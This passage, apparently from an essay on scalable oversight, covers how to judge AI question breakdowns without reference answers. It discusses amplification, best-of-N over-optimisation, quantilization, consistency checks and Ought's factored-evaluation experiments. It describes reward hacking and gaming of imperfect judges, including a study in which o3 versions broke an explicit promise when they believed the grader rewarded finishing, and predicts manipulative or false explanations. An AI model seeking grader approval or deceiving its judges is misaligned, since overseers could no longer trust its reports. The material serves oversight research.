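Rewarding the plan worked better than rewarding the answer, probably because a poor report doesn't show which part of the process failed. This is encouraging for a judge who has no reference answer, but the prepared list of points works like a partial reference. If the list omits bleeding, the planner isn't rewarded for including it. Hussain and colleagues also warn that their automatic matching can give too much credit to text that resembles a listed point but is incomplete.

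The reward has some protection against padding because each extra search adds less than the one before. Part of the reward is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of searches, so going from one search to two adds 0.5, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01.

### Saunders's two update rules

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, posting as William_S, 2019) describes two ways to use search in the distil step of iterated amplification. M1 is the current model, and M2 is an amplified version made from many copies of M1. M2 can rate any answer X to a question Y by answering "How good is answer X to Y?" If Y asks for a breakdown, M2 can rate each proposed breakdown in this way.

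The imitation rule has three steps:

1. Take M1's own answer as the best so far, X*.
2. Draw another possible answer and have M2 rate it. If it rates higher than X*, it becomes the new X*. Repeat for a chosen number of samples.
3. Adjust the model to make X* more likely.

The alternative is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. M1 produces an answer X according to its current probabilities, M2 rates it, and the developers adjust the model in proportion to

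M2's rating of X × ∇ log p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that the model gives X, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. For the same answer, a rating of 0.8 produces an adjustment four times as large as a rating of 0.2. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, over many samples the highly rated answers become more likely and the rest become less likely.

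Saunders claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both rules converge on the answer that M2 rates highest. In practice, the imitation rule might produce fewer surprises and learn faster from good human examples, while REINFORCE might learn faster if the examples were poor or hard to copy. He thought that with either rule the system could learn to decompose problems better than the people it first learned from, but might also end up behaving very differently from them.

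Rohin Shah objected that both rules were reinforcement learning. The rule Saunders called imitation is a random search for a high rating, followed by training on the winner. For actual imitation, Shah suggested asking M2 the question directly many times and training M1 to give the same answers. Wei Dai made a related point about safety. M2 might deliberately search only a little, and a faithful imitator should copy that limited search instead of finding the maximum.

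Saunders replied that he was imagining a human who may do anything, including search every possible answer for the one with the highest rating. Developers could tell the human to search less, but they would have to work out which limits are safe, and the system might be hard to keep capable under them. Shah and Dai seem right about the general case. The two rules converge because Saunders built a search for the maximum into both. Copying a doctor who thinks of three breakdowns and picks one won't give the same result as that search.

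Dai's other objection, which Saunders agreed with, applies to both rules. If M2 overrates some bad answer, M1 will eventually produce that answer in a long enough training run, and the reward will make it more likely until M1 gives it almost every time.

### How selection inflates the score

This problem can appear even when the judge has no serious flaw. Suppose each breakdown's score is its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's true quality averages only about 1.77.

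| Candidates (N) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect judge | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Searching still helps here, but the doctor should expect the winner's true quality to be only half its score. Improving her judgement may also help more than looking at more candidates. Halving the standard deviation of her errors raises the quality of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24, which is nearly as good as looking at 1,000 candidates with her original errors.

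The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the results from what the proposer would normally produce. For best-of-N, it is

log N − (N − 1)/N

using natural logarithms. To see why, take a breakdown that scores higher than a fraction u of the proposer's output. Selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to appear. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among the winners. For them, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

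Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones almost never occur, so a very high score usually means fairly good quality together with fairly good luck. Heavy-tailed errors include a few enormous ones, and a very high score is then more likely to come from one of these than from good quality.

Suppose one breakdown in 100 contains a phrase that raises the judge's score by 10, whatever the breakdown's quality. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains such a phrase, and if one does, it will almost certainly win. The winner's average quality falls to about 0.77, below the 0.99 expected with only ten candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kwa and colleagues (2024) of the extreme version, "catastrophic Goodhart". The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a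 target.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly for an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer) to supply the "true" preferences. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, used the smaller models to choose answers, and scored the chosen answers with the large model.

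The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the judge. R peaks when d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data led to better results. Independent normal errors would never have made the true reward fall, so these judges must have had worse ones.

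*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the effect of adding candidates changes direction at most once, so there is at most one ideal number, beyond which the true reward declines. An imperfect score doesn't have to cause a decline. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a judge who adds the same amount to every score still ranks everything correctly. The decline comes from errors that favour whatever the search tends to select. In one case the paper reports, copying the expected vocabulary raised the rated match of a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without making the model more precise at identifying defects.

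Filtering out bad candidates first may not be enough. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) finds that choosing the highest-scoring candidate that passes an imperfect check can amplify the check's mistakes. For example, short breakdowns may look clearer because they leave things out. If so, a doctor who picks the clearest breakdown that passed a completeness check is more likely to get an incomplete one that passed by mistake.

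The useful amount of search also depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons available for training the judge, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, the limit stops rising. They tested the prediction with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The best achievable reward grew roughly with √(log M), though for the smallest judge log M fitted almost as well. If the square-root form is right, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The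 comparisons in this experiment also came from a model whose preferences counted as correct by definition, and the doctor has no such source.

A proposer may also learn to aim directly at the judge's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

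| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so by the late stage the model's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A proposer like this might leave out the question about bleeding if it believed the judge preferred short lists, even if it knew the question mattered.

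### Limiting the search

Developers can penalise a proposer for moving away from the behaviour that people demonstrated. This keeps some of the safety of imitation but also penalises good ideas that are unusual. If the demonstrators ask about bleeding in one breakdown out of 1,000, a proposer that always asks about it has a divergence of at least log 1,000, or about 6.9. If they never ask, the divergence is infinite. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The true reward at any given distance from the starting model was no better than without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

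Dai suggested quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of candidates instead of taking the maximum. If the proposer chooses from the top tenth of its normal output, no breakdown becomes more than ten times as likely. A misleading breakdown that normally appears once in 100,000 attempts will appear at most once in 10,000. The table uses the same model of quality and error as before, with and without the phrase that adds 10 to the score.

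| Method of choosing | True quality, normal errors only | True quality, one in 100 has the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| At random from the top tenth of a large pool | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Quantilization does best when the judge's errors aren't well behaved, but it loses a good deal of quality when they are. It won't help if nearly every breakdown in the top tenth leaves out bleeding. The guarantee also weakens if developers train the proposer on its top tenth and then repeat the process with the new proposer. A misleading breakdown could become up to 100 times as likely after two rounds and 1,000 times as likely after three.

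A judge who doesn't know which kind of errors to expect may get a hint from the scores. Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method that *Whether or Where?* also describes, estimates the shape of the scores' tail and uses it to set how cautiously to choose.

Saunders hoped that M2 could put more effort into judging each new candidate as the number grew. If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent with 100 candidates and 63 per cent with 10,000. To keep the total chance below 1 per cent however long the search lasts, the judge could limit the nth candidate's chance to 1 per cent divided by n(n + 1). For the hundredth candidate, that is about one in a million. If every candidate were misleading and each check independently missed one in ten, the judge would need about six checks for the hundredth candidate and eight for the thousandth.

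That is feasible, but only if the checks are independent. Saunders also suggested rejecting many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. He thought both ideas still had to be shown to work.

Under *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, each step the proposer takes earns only its immediate reward plus the judge's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also earns credit for rewards that arrive later, so a proposer might learn to open with "Is she otherwise healthy?" because judges who have read a "yes" are less critical of what follows. *MONA* gives the question no credit for that effect. The question can still earn approval by sounding more useful than it is, but a single misleading step should be easier to deal with than a strategy spread over many.

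*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* accepts that process-based supervision avoids rewarding an AI for gaining power through the real-world effects of its actions. But this training still teaches the AI to make each step look good. The essay predicts that the AI's explanations will grow more elaborate, then manipulative, and eventually false where the judge can't check them. It also predicts a large loss of capability, because the AI would not care whether the project succeeded. That loss seems smaller for breakdowns of questions with no reference answer, since there is no known outcome to learn from.

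In a separate online discussion with Dai, Christiano argued that developers must fix the judge's vulnerabilities anyway. Trying many actions and taking the highest-rated one is a good algorithm, and he thought an AI system would need it to be competitive. Amplification also involves optimisation even without reinforcement learning, because people search for good answers themselves and amplification strengthens their search.

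Dai replied that a search by the overseer is probably safer than one by a training algorithm. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to test and avoid those likely to trigger a flaw in the rating, while a training algorithm can only follow limits its designers set in advance for every case. Both arguments apply to the doctor. She will compare breakdowns however her assistant was trained, so a weakness for impressive phrases will hurt her either way. But she can stop after ten breakdowns, or recheck one that seems too good, while a long training run is likely to result in an assistant that uses an impressive phrase every time.

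## Answering through the breakdown and looking for disagreement

Once her helpers have answered the subquestions, the doctor can test the breakdown without a reference answer by comparing answers that ought to match, such as a colleague's direct answer and the answer the breakdown leads to. She can treat any mismatch as a warning.

To keep the comparison simple, suppose she makes the iron question yes-or-no: should this patient start iron tablets now, without further investigation? A colleague reads the notes and answers directly. The helpers answer the four subquestions, and the combining rule turns their answers into a yes or a no.

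### What agreement is worth

Suppose each method is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the methods agree 68 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94 per cent of the time.

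But the colleague and the helpers may rely on the same notes, or on similar AI models, and make the same mistakes. Suppose both methods are wrong together 12 per cent of the time. Each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time in total, so each is wrong alone 8 per cent of the time, which leaves 72 per cent where both are right. They now agree 84 per cent of the time, and when they do, they are right 72 times out of 84, or about 86 per cent of the time. If each method is wrong with probability e, and both are wrong together with probability w, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

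(1 − 2e + w) / (1 − 2e + 2w)

The table uses e = 20 per cent.

| Both wrong together | Methods agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 16% | 92% | 83% |
| 20% (every error shared) | 100% | 80% |

As the methods share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The doctor can't tell from the agreement rate which row describes her methods. Two independent methods that were each right about 91 per cent of the time would also agree 84 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their agreed answers would be right. To distinguish that case from the 12 per cent row, she would need questions whose answers she knows.

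Disagreement can expose more errors when a question has more than two possible answers, because two wrong answers may differ. But wrong answers often match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that on HELM, a standard collection of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The rate was slightly higher for models from the same company, and it rose with the models' accuracy.

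The threefold overlap in the 12 per cent row is probably realistic. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated them with changes such as new wording or reordered options. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 shared items. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of those each model was also highly consistent across the variations. Over the whole experiment, 60 per cent of wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Even so, answers below that score were wrong about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the rest. Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to check an answer further, though consistent answers need checking too.

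Agreement among a model's answers may be least reliable as a sign that an answer is right on the hardest questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), small models answered each hard science problem many times, and the most common answer was taken as final. Where agreement was highest, that answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6 per cent for a Llama model. The Llama model did better where its answers agreed least. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a 61 to 85 per cent chance that a right answer has more agreement behind it than a wrong one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

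### Direct and decomposed answers

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested the doctor's first comparison on twelve models and four sets of two-step questions. They asked each model for a direct answer. Then they asked it the first subquestion, inserted its reply into the second, and compared the resulting answer with the direct one. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how to plug the output of one operation into another.

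Models whose two answers matched more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. A line fitted to eleven of the models predicted the twelfth model's accuracy from its match rate to within 3 percentage points on average. Agreement among ten repeated answers predicted accuracy to within 4.6 percentage points.

The doctor has only one question, so she cares more about whether a match means that a particular answer is right. Adding the comparison to a score based on three repeated answers raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by 9 to 16 percentage points. The combined score took twice as many model calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. But the comparison also helped when added to ten repeated answers, though by less. In five models that reason at length before answering, repeated answers alone were a better signal than the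 comparison alone, though the comparison still added information.

Human annotators wrote the breakdowns for the twelve models, so the experiment mainly tested the models. The doctor wants to test the breakdown, and one of the examples shows how a mismatch between the direct answer and the breakdown's answer can help. The question asks which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, belongs to. The model correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly. Through the breakdown, it gave his birthplace as Sicyon, was then asked what Sicyon is a part of, and replied with the region, Corinthia. Bottman and colleagues count this as a failure of their test because it cast doubt on a right answer. But the mismatch is useful for judging the breakdown, because it exposed that the second subquestion had lost the word "mythology".

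### Different breakdowns of the same question

The doctor can also have her helpers work through a second breakdown. Rewording the same four questions wouldn't help much, because the new version would also leave out bleeding. But splitting the deficiency into intake and loss would lead to a question about blood loss. If the patient is losing blood, the advice becomes "not yet", and from the difference between the two answers the doctor could notice a gap she may have missed when reading the first breakdown.

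Some evidence suggests that making two routes differ in form reduces shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) used models to translate programming tasks into formal specifications. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, pairs of specifications agreed on the same wrong meaning at a measured rate of 10.1 per cent when both were in the same formal language and 5.7 per cent when they were in different ones. On another set, HumanEval+, the rate fell only from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent, so most of the shared errors remained.

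The usual way to use several breakdowns is to take a vote on their answers. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system, tries this on 1,000 questions that require several facts, answering each top-level breakdown separately. The researchers kept to a single breakdown because it was more cost-effective. A vote also discards the minority answers, which a doctor looking for faults most wants to see. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

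*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. This takes less compute than comparing two answers, because the second model doesn't have to generate its own. It complements repeated sampling, which can't reveal a mistake that the first model makes every time.

### Whether the sub-answers drive the final answer

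These comparisons assume that the decomposed answer comes from the sub-answers. An AI model might instead arrive at "yes" from the wording of the original question and then write four sub-answers to fit. Its direct and decomposed answers would then always match, as in the last row of the table on agreement, and the doctor would learn nothing from the match.

A perturbation test checks for this by changing or removing a sub-answer to see whether the final answer changes. If the doctor changes the answer to "Does she lack iron?" to no and the assistant still recommends tablets, the recommendation doesn't depend on that answer in the way the rule requires.

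*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of these tests on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned in three ways. In chain of thought, it wrote free-form steps. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

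The researchers cut the reasoning short at different points to see how soon the model reached its usual answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step and had the model rewrite everything after it. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
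| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Ordinary accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Factored decomposition made the final answer depend most on the sub-answers, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. It was still slightly more accurate than answering directly after seeing worked examples, which scored 79.7 per cent. The wrong suggestion probably did less harm because the model answered the subquestions in separate contexts, where it couldn't see the suggestion.

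About two-thirds of the inserted mistakes didn't change the answer even in factored decomposition. Some of them may have been in steps that didn't matter, so the model didn't necessarily ignore two-thirds of its reasoning. The result also depends on whether the model rewrites the steps that follow a change. *LIFT* (2025) explains that a change usually has less effect when later steps stay fixed, because they may still contain the old result. If the doctor changes the blood result, she should also redo any answer that relied on it.

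*Breaking the Chain*, a later paper by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), made the test stricter by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate answers into a verdict, so each change has exactly one correct effect. The researchers tested twelve models. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with yes-or-no subquestions, the models' verdicts matched their own sub-answers about 72 per cent of the time. The verdicts matched both before and after the researchers edited the sub-answers only about 49 per cent of the time. The models generally followed edits that introduced a mistake more readily than edits that corrected one.

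Larger models weren't always better. On a task that involved tracing a short program, the largest model's score fell from 74 to 16 per cent when it also had to follow edits to the trace. More capable models seem to have worked out the result directly from the program and ignored the edited trace. Telling models to trust the edited answers produced small and inconsistent improvements. Having them pass the answers to a tool that applied the rule worked much better, reducing the gap to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. If the doctor can write down the combining rule, she should therefore let a program apply it.

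### Rebuilding the answer from the sub-answers alone

A final answer can also rest on information that never appeared in the sub-answers. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) has a measure that can reveal this, coverage, which is how often a model can reproduce the correct final answer from the steps and their answers, without the original question. The paper uses it to score breakdowns from its own system, which splits problems into steps to find where weaker models fail. It also scores them on redundancy, the share of intermediate answers that are pairwise identical.

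| Problems | Redundancy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and times (ToT Arithmetic) | 8.3% | 99.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4.2% | 87.5% |
| Hard mathematics (Math-Hard) | 6.0% | 99.3% |

The redundancy measure suits numerical answers, where two identical results may mean that a step has been repeated. It would be misleading for the iron breakdown, where the answers yes, yes, yes, no contain three matching pairs out of six even though no two questions overlap.

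Measuring coverage requires knowing the final answer, and so did an earlier step that filtered the problems. An and colleagues kept a problem only if the model that wrote the breakdown could reach the known answer from every partial solution, which cut Math-Hard from about 1,320 problems to 773. This selection may partly explain the high coverage. They also tested whether the intermediate answers themselves helped the models. They took date problems that three models had solved only when given some of those answers, and replaced the answers with blanks. Accuracy fell from 100 to about 12 per cent.

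Even without a known answer, the doctor can give the four subquestions and their answers to a new helper and ask for a recommendation. The helper should know the doctor's main question but not see the patient's notes. The doctor then compares this recommendation with one from someone who has seen everything. If they match, the sub-answers are enough to reproduce the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be wrong.

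A mismatch is more informative. Suppose the colleague advises against tablets because the notes mention black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. The helper can't reach that advice from the answers yes, yes, yes, no, so the colleague must be using something the breakdown left out. The doctor can also give the same four answers to several helpers. If their recommendations differ, the combining rule is probably too vague.

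### Finding the fault

When the colleague answers no and the breakdown leads to yes, the doctor knows that something is wrong but not where. The breakdown may lack a question or have a bad rule, one of the sub-answers may be wrong, or the colleague may be mistaken. She can narrow it down in steps:

1. Check that both answered the same question. The colleague may be rejecting tablets alone, while the helpers would accept tablets alongside an examination of the gut.
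2. Apply the combining rule again to the recorded answers. If yes, yes, yes, no doesn't produce "take the tablets", someone misapplied the rule the first time.
3. Ask the colleague to assume that all four sub-answers are true and to answer again. If the answer changes to yes, the colleague probably doubted one of the four, so the doctor should recheck that one, for example by repeating the blood test.
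4. If the colleague still answers no, ask what could make tablets a bad idea even though all four answers are true. "She might be bleeding" identifies a missing question. If the colleague can't name anything, the direct answer deserves less weight.
5. Add the missing question, update the rule, get an answer and run the breakdown again.

If an examination finds bleeding, the colleague was right and the original breakdown was incomplete. If it finds none, the advice is yes again, but the breakdown should still include the question about bleeding.

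When nobody can say what is wrong, the doctor can merge some of the subquestions and see when the answer changes, an idea from *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026). The paper's example asks who was First Lady when the Second World War ended, which breaks into when the war ended, who was president then, and who his wife was. A small Llama model correctly answered "Bess Truman" when it took all three steps separately and when it merged either neighbouring pair, but it answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" when it took the whole question at once. The three matching answers suggest that the direct answer is the wrong one, though they share some steps and so aren't independent.

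A breakdown with n questions, counting the final combining question, can be merged in 2^(n−1) ways, so the iron breakdown can be merged in 16. The doctor needn't try them all, and could start by merging the second and third questions into "Do tablets reduce tiredness in patients like her?" If both separate answers were yes but trials show that tablets don't reduce tiredness, the fault lies in how the two answers fit together. For example, the tablets may raise iron levels, but too little to reduce tiredness.

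She shouldn't keep adjusting the breakdown just to match the colleague's answer. The breakdown would then repeat the colleague's mistakes, and the match would no longer count as evidence. Training a proposer to produce matching answers carries the same risk on a larger scale, and Bottman and colleagues advise against using their measure as the only training target. A proposer could score well by producing only questions that lead back to the direct answer, and the breakdown would also leave out bleeding if that answer did.

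## Dividing the work of judging among helpers

So far the doctor has done most of the judging herself, which is feasible for four subquestions. She couldn't judge hundreds of them, or a breakdown in a field she doesn't know. But "Is this a good breakdown?" is also a question, so she can break it down too and give the resulting subquestions to helpers.

For the iron breakdown, she might ask whether someone can answer each subquestion, whether the combining rule gives sensible advice for every set of answers, and whether anything else could change the advice. The last of these is the hardest, so the helper who gets it splits it again:

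1. What causes low iron?
2. Which of those causes do the four subquestions cover?
3. Would any of the others change the advice?

One helper copies the causes from a medical textbook. Another compares that list with the four subquestions and finds that none of them covers bleeding. A third reads about bleeding and reports that it would change the advice. None of the helpers has to be a doctor or think of bleeding unprompted.

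Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, describes a similar case. Someone is choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery, and two experts give her opposite advice. She can't tell which expert is right, or even which of two lists of factors is better. One list starts with appearance and effectiveness, and the other starts with fraud and mutations. But she can ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which ones the latest clinical trial mentions. If the experts disagree about what the posts discuss, she can read them. She then knows enough to choose between the lists, and a list of factors is already most of a breakdown of the question. Ought calls this method factored evaluation.

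### Where the regress ends

Splitting up the judging brings back the original problem, because whoever chose the questions about the iron breakdown could have chosen badly. If the helper had asked "Which foods contain iron?" instead of "What causes low iron?", nobody would have found the bleeding. So somebody should also judge how the judging was broken down, then judge the breakdown used for that judgment, and so on.

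The regress is meant to end at questions a person can settle unaided, such as whether a textbook page mentions bleeding. Each split therefore has to produce easier questions, which is fairly simple to arrange. Making sure each split is a good one is harder, because at every level someone who sees only a question and its subquestions has to recognise whether answers to the subquestions would settle the question. The doctor found this judgement difficult for the top question, but it should be easier for smaller ones.

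Judging questions are also similar from case to case. "Could anything else change the answer?" applies to any breakdown, so people can improve one judging procedure over many cases, including cases where they know the answer. Christiano and Saunders suggested going further in Ought's experiments by having the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between two answers, and then follow it. The judge then doesn't have to design a procedure, but an expert who wants to mislead her can recommend a bad one.

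### Keeping the judge ahead of the proposer

A judge with helpers must be able to detect the flaws in any breakdown the proposer can produce. When the helpers are copies of the proposer, as in Saunders's version of iterated amplification, the judge's advantage is that it can have dozens of copies check a breakdown the proposer wrote in one attempt.

This works only if the checking can be divided. If seeing why bleeding matters takes one long train of thought, twenty copies that each think briefly may do no better than one. The helpers also need to know what the proposer knows. A proposer that has read the patient's full history could leave out a question because the answer would be inconvenient, and helpers who haven't read the history wouldn't notice. As a remedy, Christiano suggests informed oversight, which gives the overseer a view of the proposer's internal workings, for example through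 a second system that shares the proposer's learned parameters and explains its reasoning.

The helpers also need a reason to be candid. If developers train them on the judge's approval, they have the same incentive as the proposer to please her, and strong selection for approval will favour any trick that earns it. Ought addresses this by setting two experts against each other, so that each gains by exposing the other.

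The judge must also stay more capable than the model proposing the breakdowns. Each round of training brings that model roughly up to the level of the judge working with helpers, and the judge moves ahead again by using the improved model as a helper. On a question where more helpers add nothing, the model catches up and the judge can no longer tell a good breakdown from one that only looks good.

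### From splitting tasks to splitting evaluation

In its early experiments, Ought had participants break a task into parts, delegate the parts and assemble the results. In March 2019, it switched to having them break down the evaluation of someone else's answers. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant now decided which of two proposed lists was better.

Ought gave four reasons for the change. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, decomposition doesn't need to reproduce their work. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. Finally, when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, training it requires a way to tell which imperfect copies are better, and evaluation provides one.

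The change lets the proposer reach an answer by any means, including ones nobody else could follow. Only the checking has to be split into small pieces. But the argument the helpers check may then have little to do with how the proposer got the answer.

In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to work out a music reviewer's opinion of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each became a new task for a different judge, who chose between the experts' answers. The experts couldn't falsify quotations from the review, so the judges could always rely on the quoted text.

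Ought couldn't show that this worked reliably. The trees were still very large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer to the main question. A single careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win, so several people had to do each piece of work. Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies participants tried suited only this game. It decided to have its staff design strategies and test them on smaller trees.

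### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought published one of these smaller tests in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert was at least 90 per cent confident was true or at least 90 per cent confident was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations to undermine each step.

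Every argument came in three versions. Depth 0 was just the claim, depth 1 added quotations for and against it, and depth 2 supported the claim with subclaims, each with its own quotations. Participants saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, one participant might assume that all the subclaims were true and judge whether the main claim followed, while another judged a single subclaim from its quotations.

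An argument passed only if every step passed. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers compared a chosen percentile of their estimates with a threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical participants. The results below use the settings that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true. The totals for depths 0 and 1 include two more arguments than the total for depth 2.

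| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51 per cent of the time, so these gains are modest. The researchers also chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the gains look better than they should. With other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was as low as 55 per cent. Participants who saw only the claims guessed correctly for 20 of 51, so the improvement at depths 1 and 2 probably came from the evidence. But the results don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1, so it is unclear whether splitting the argument helped.

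To study the mistakes, the researchers used an intermediate setting, under which 12 of the 24 true claims failed. In six of these cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. One reviewer, for example, conveyed approval of a film through a paragraph about a decent woman's run of bad luck, in which no single sentence conveyed much. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures. Because the weakest step decides the result, one mistaken verdict is also enough to make a valid argument fail.

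Nine of the 25 false claims passed under the same setting, and in eight of those cases participants overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both seemed to support the claim, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show what a review leaves out. The iron example had the same problem, but here it occurred with people whose only job was to check whether the parts supported the conclusion.

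Ought lists further limitations. The same people, who worked for Ought, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims were close to the text, so the results may be weak evidence about longer chains of inference. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument despite efforts to prevent it, and some at depth 2 saw more text than those at depth 1. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step, which suggests they didn't fully understand the task.

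### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* reports a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 while testing AI debate with human participants. Each side defends its own answer, but as in Harth's idealised version, the debaters pursue one claim at a time, so the judge has to examine only a small part of the whole. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that even they couldn't locate.

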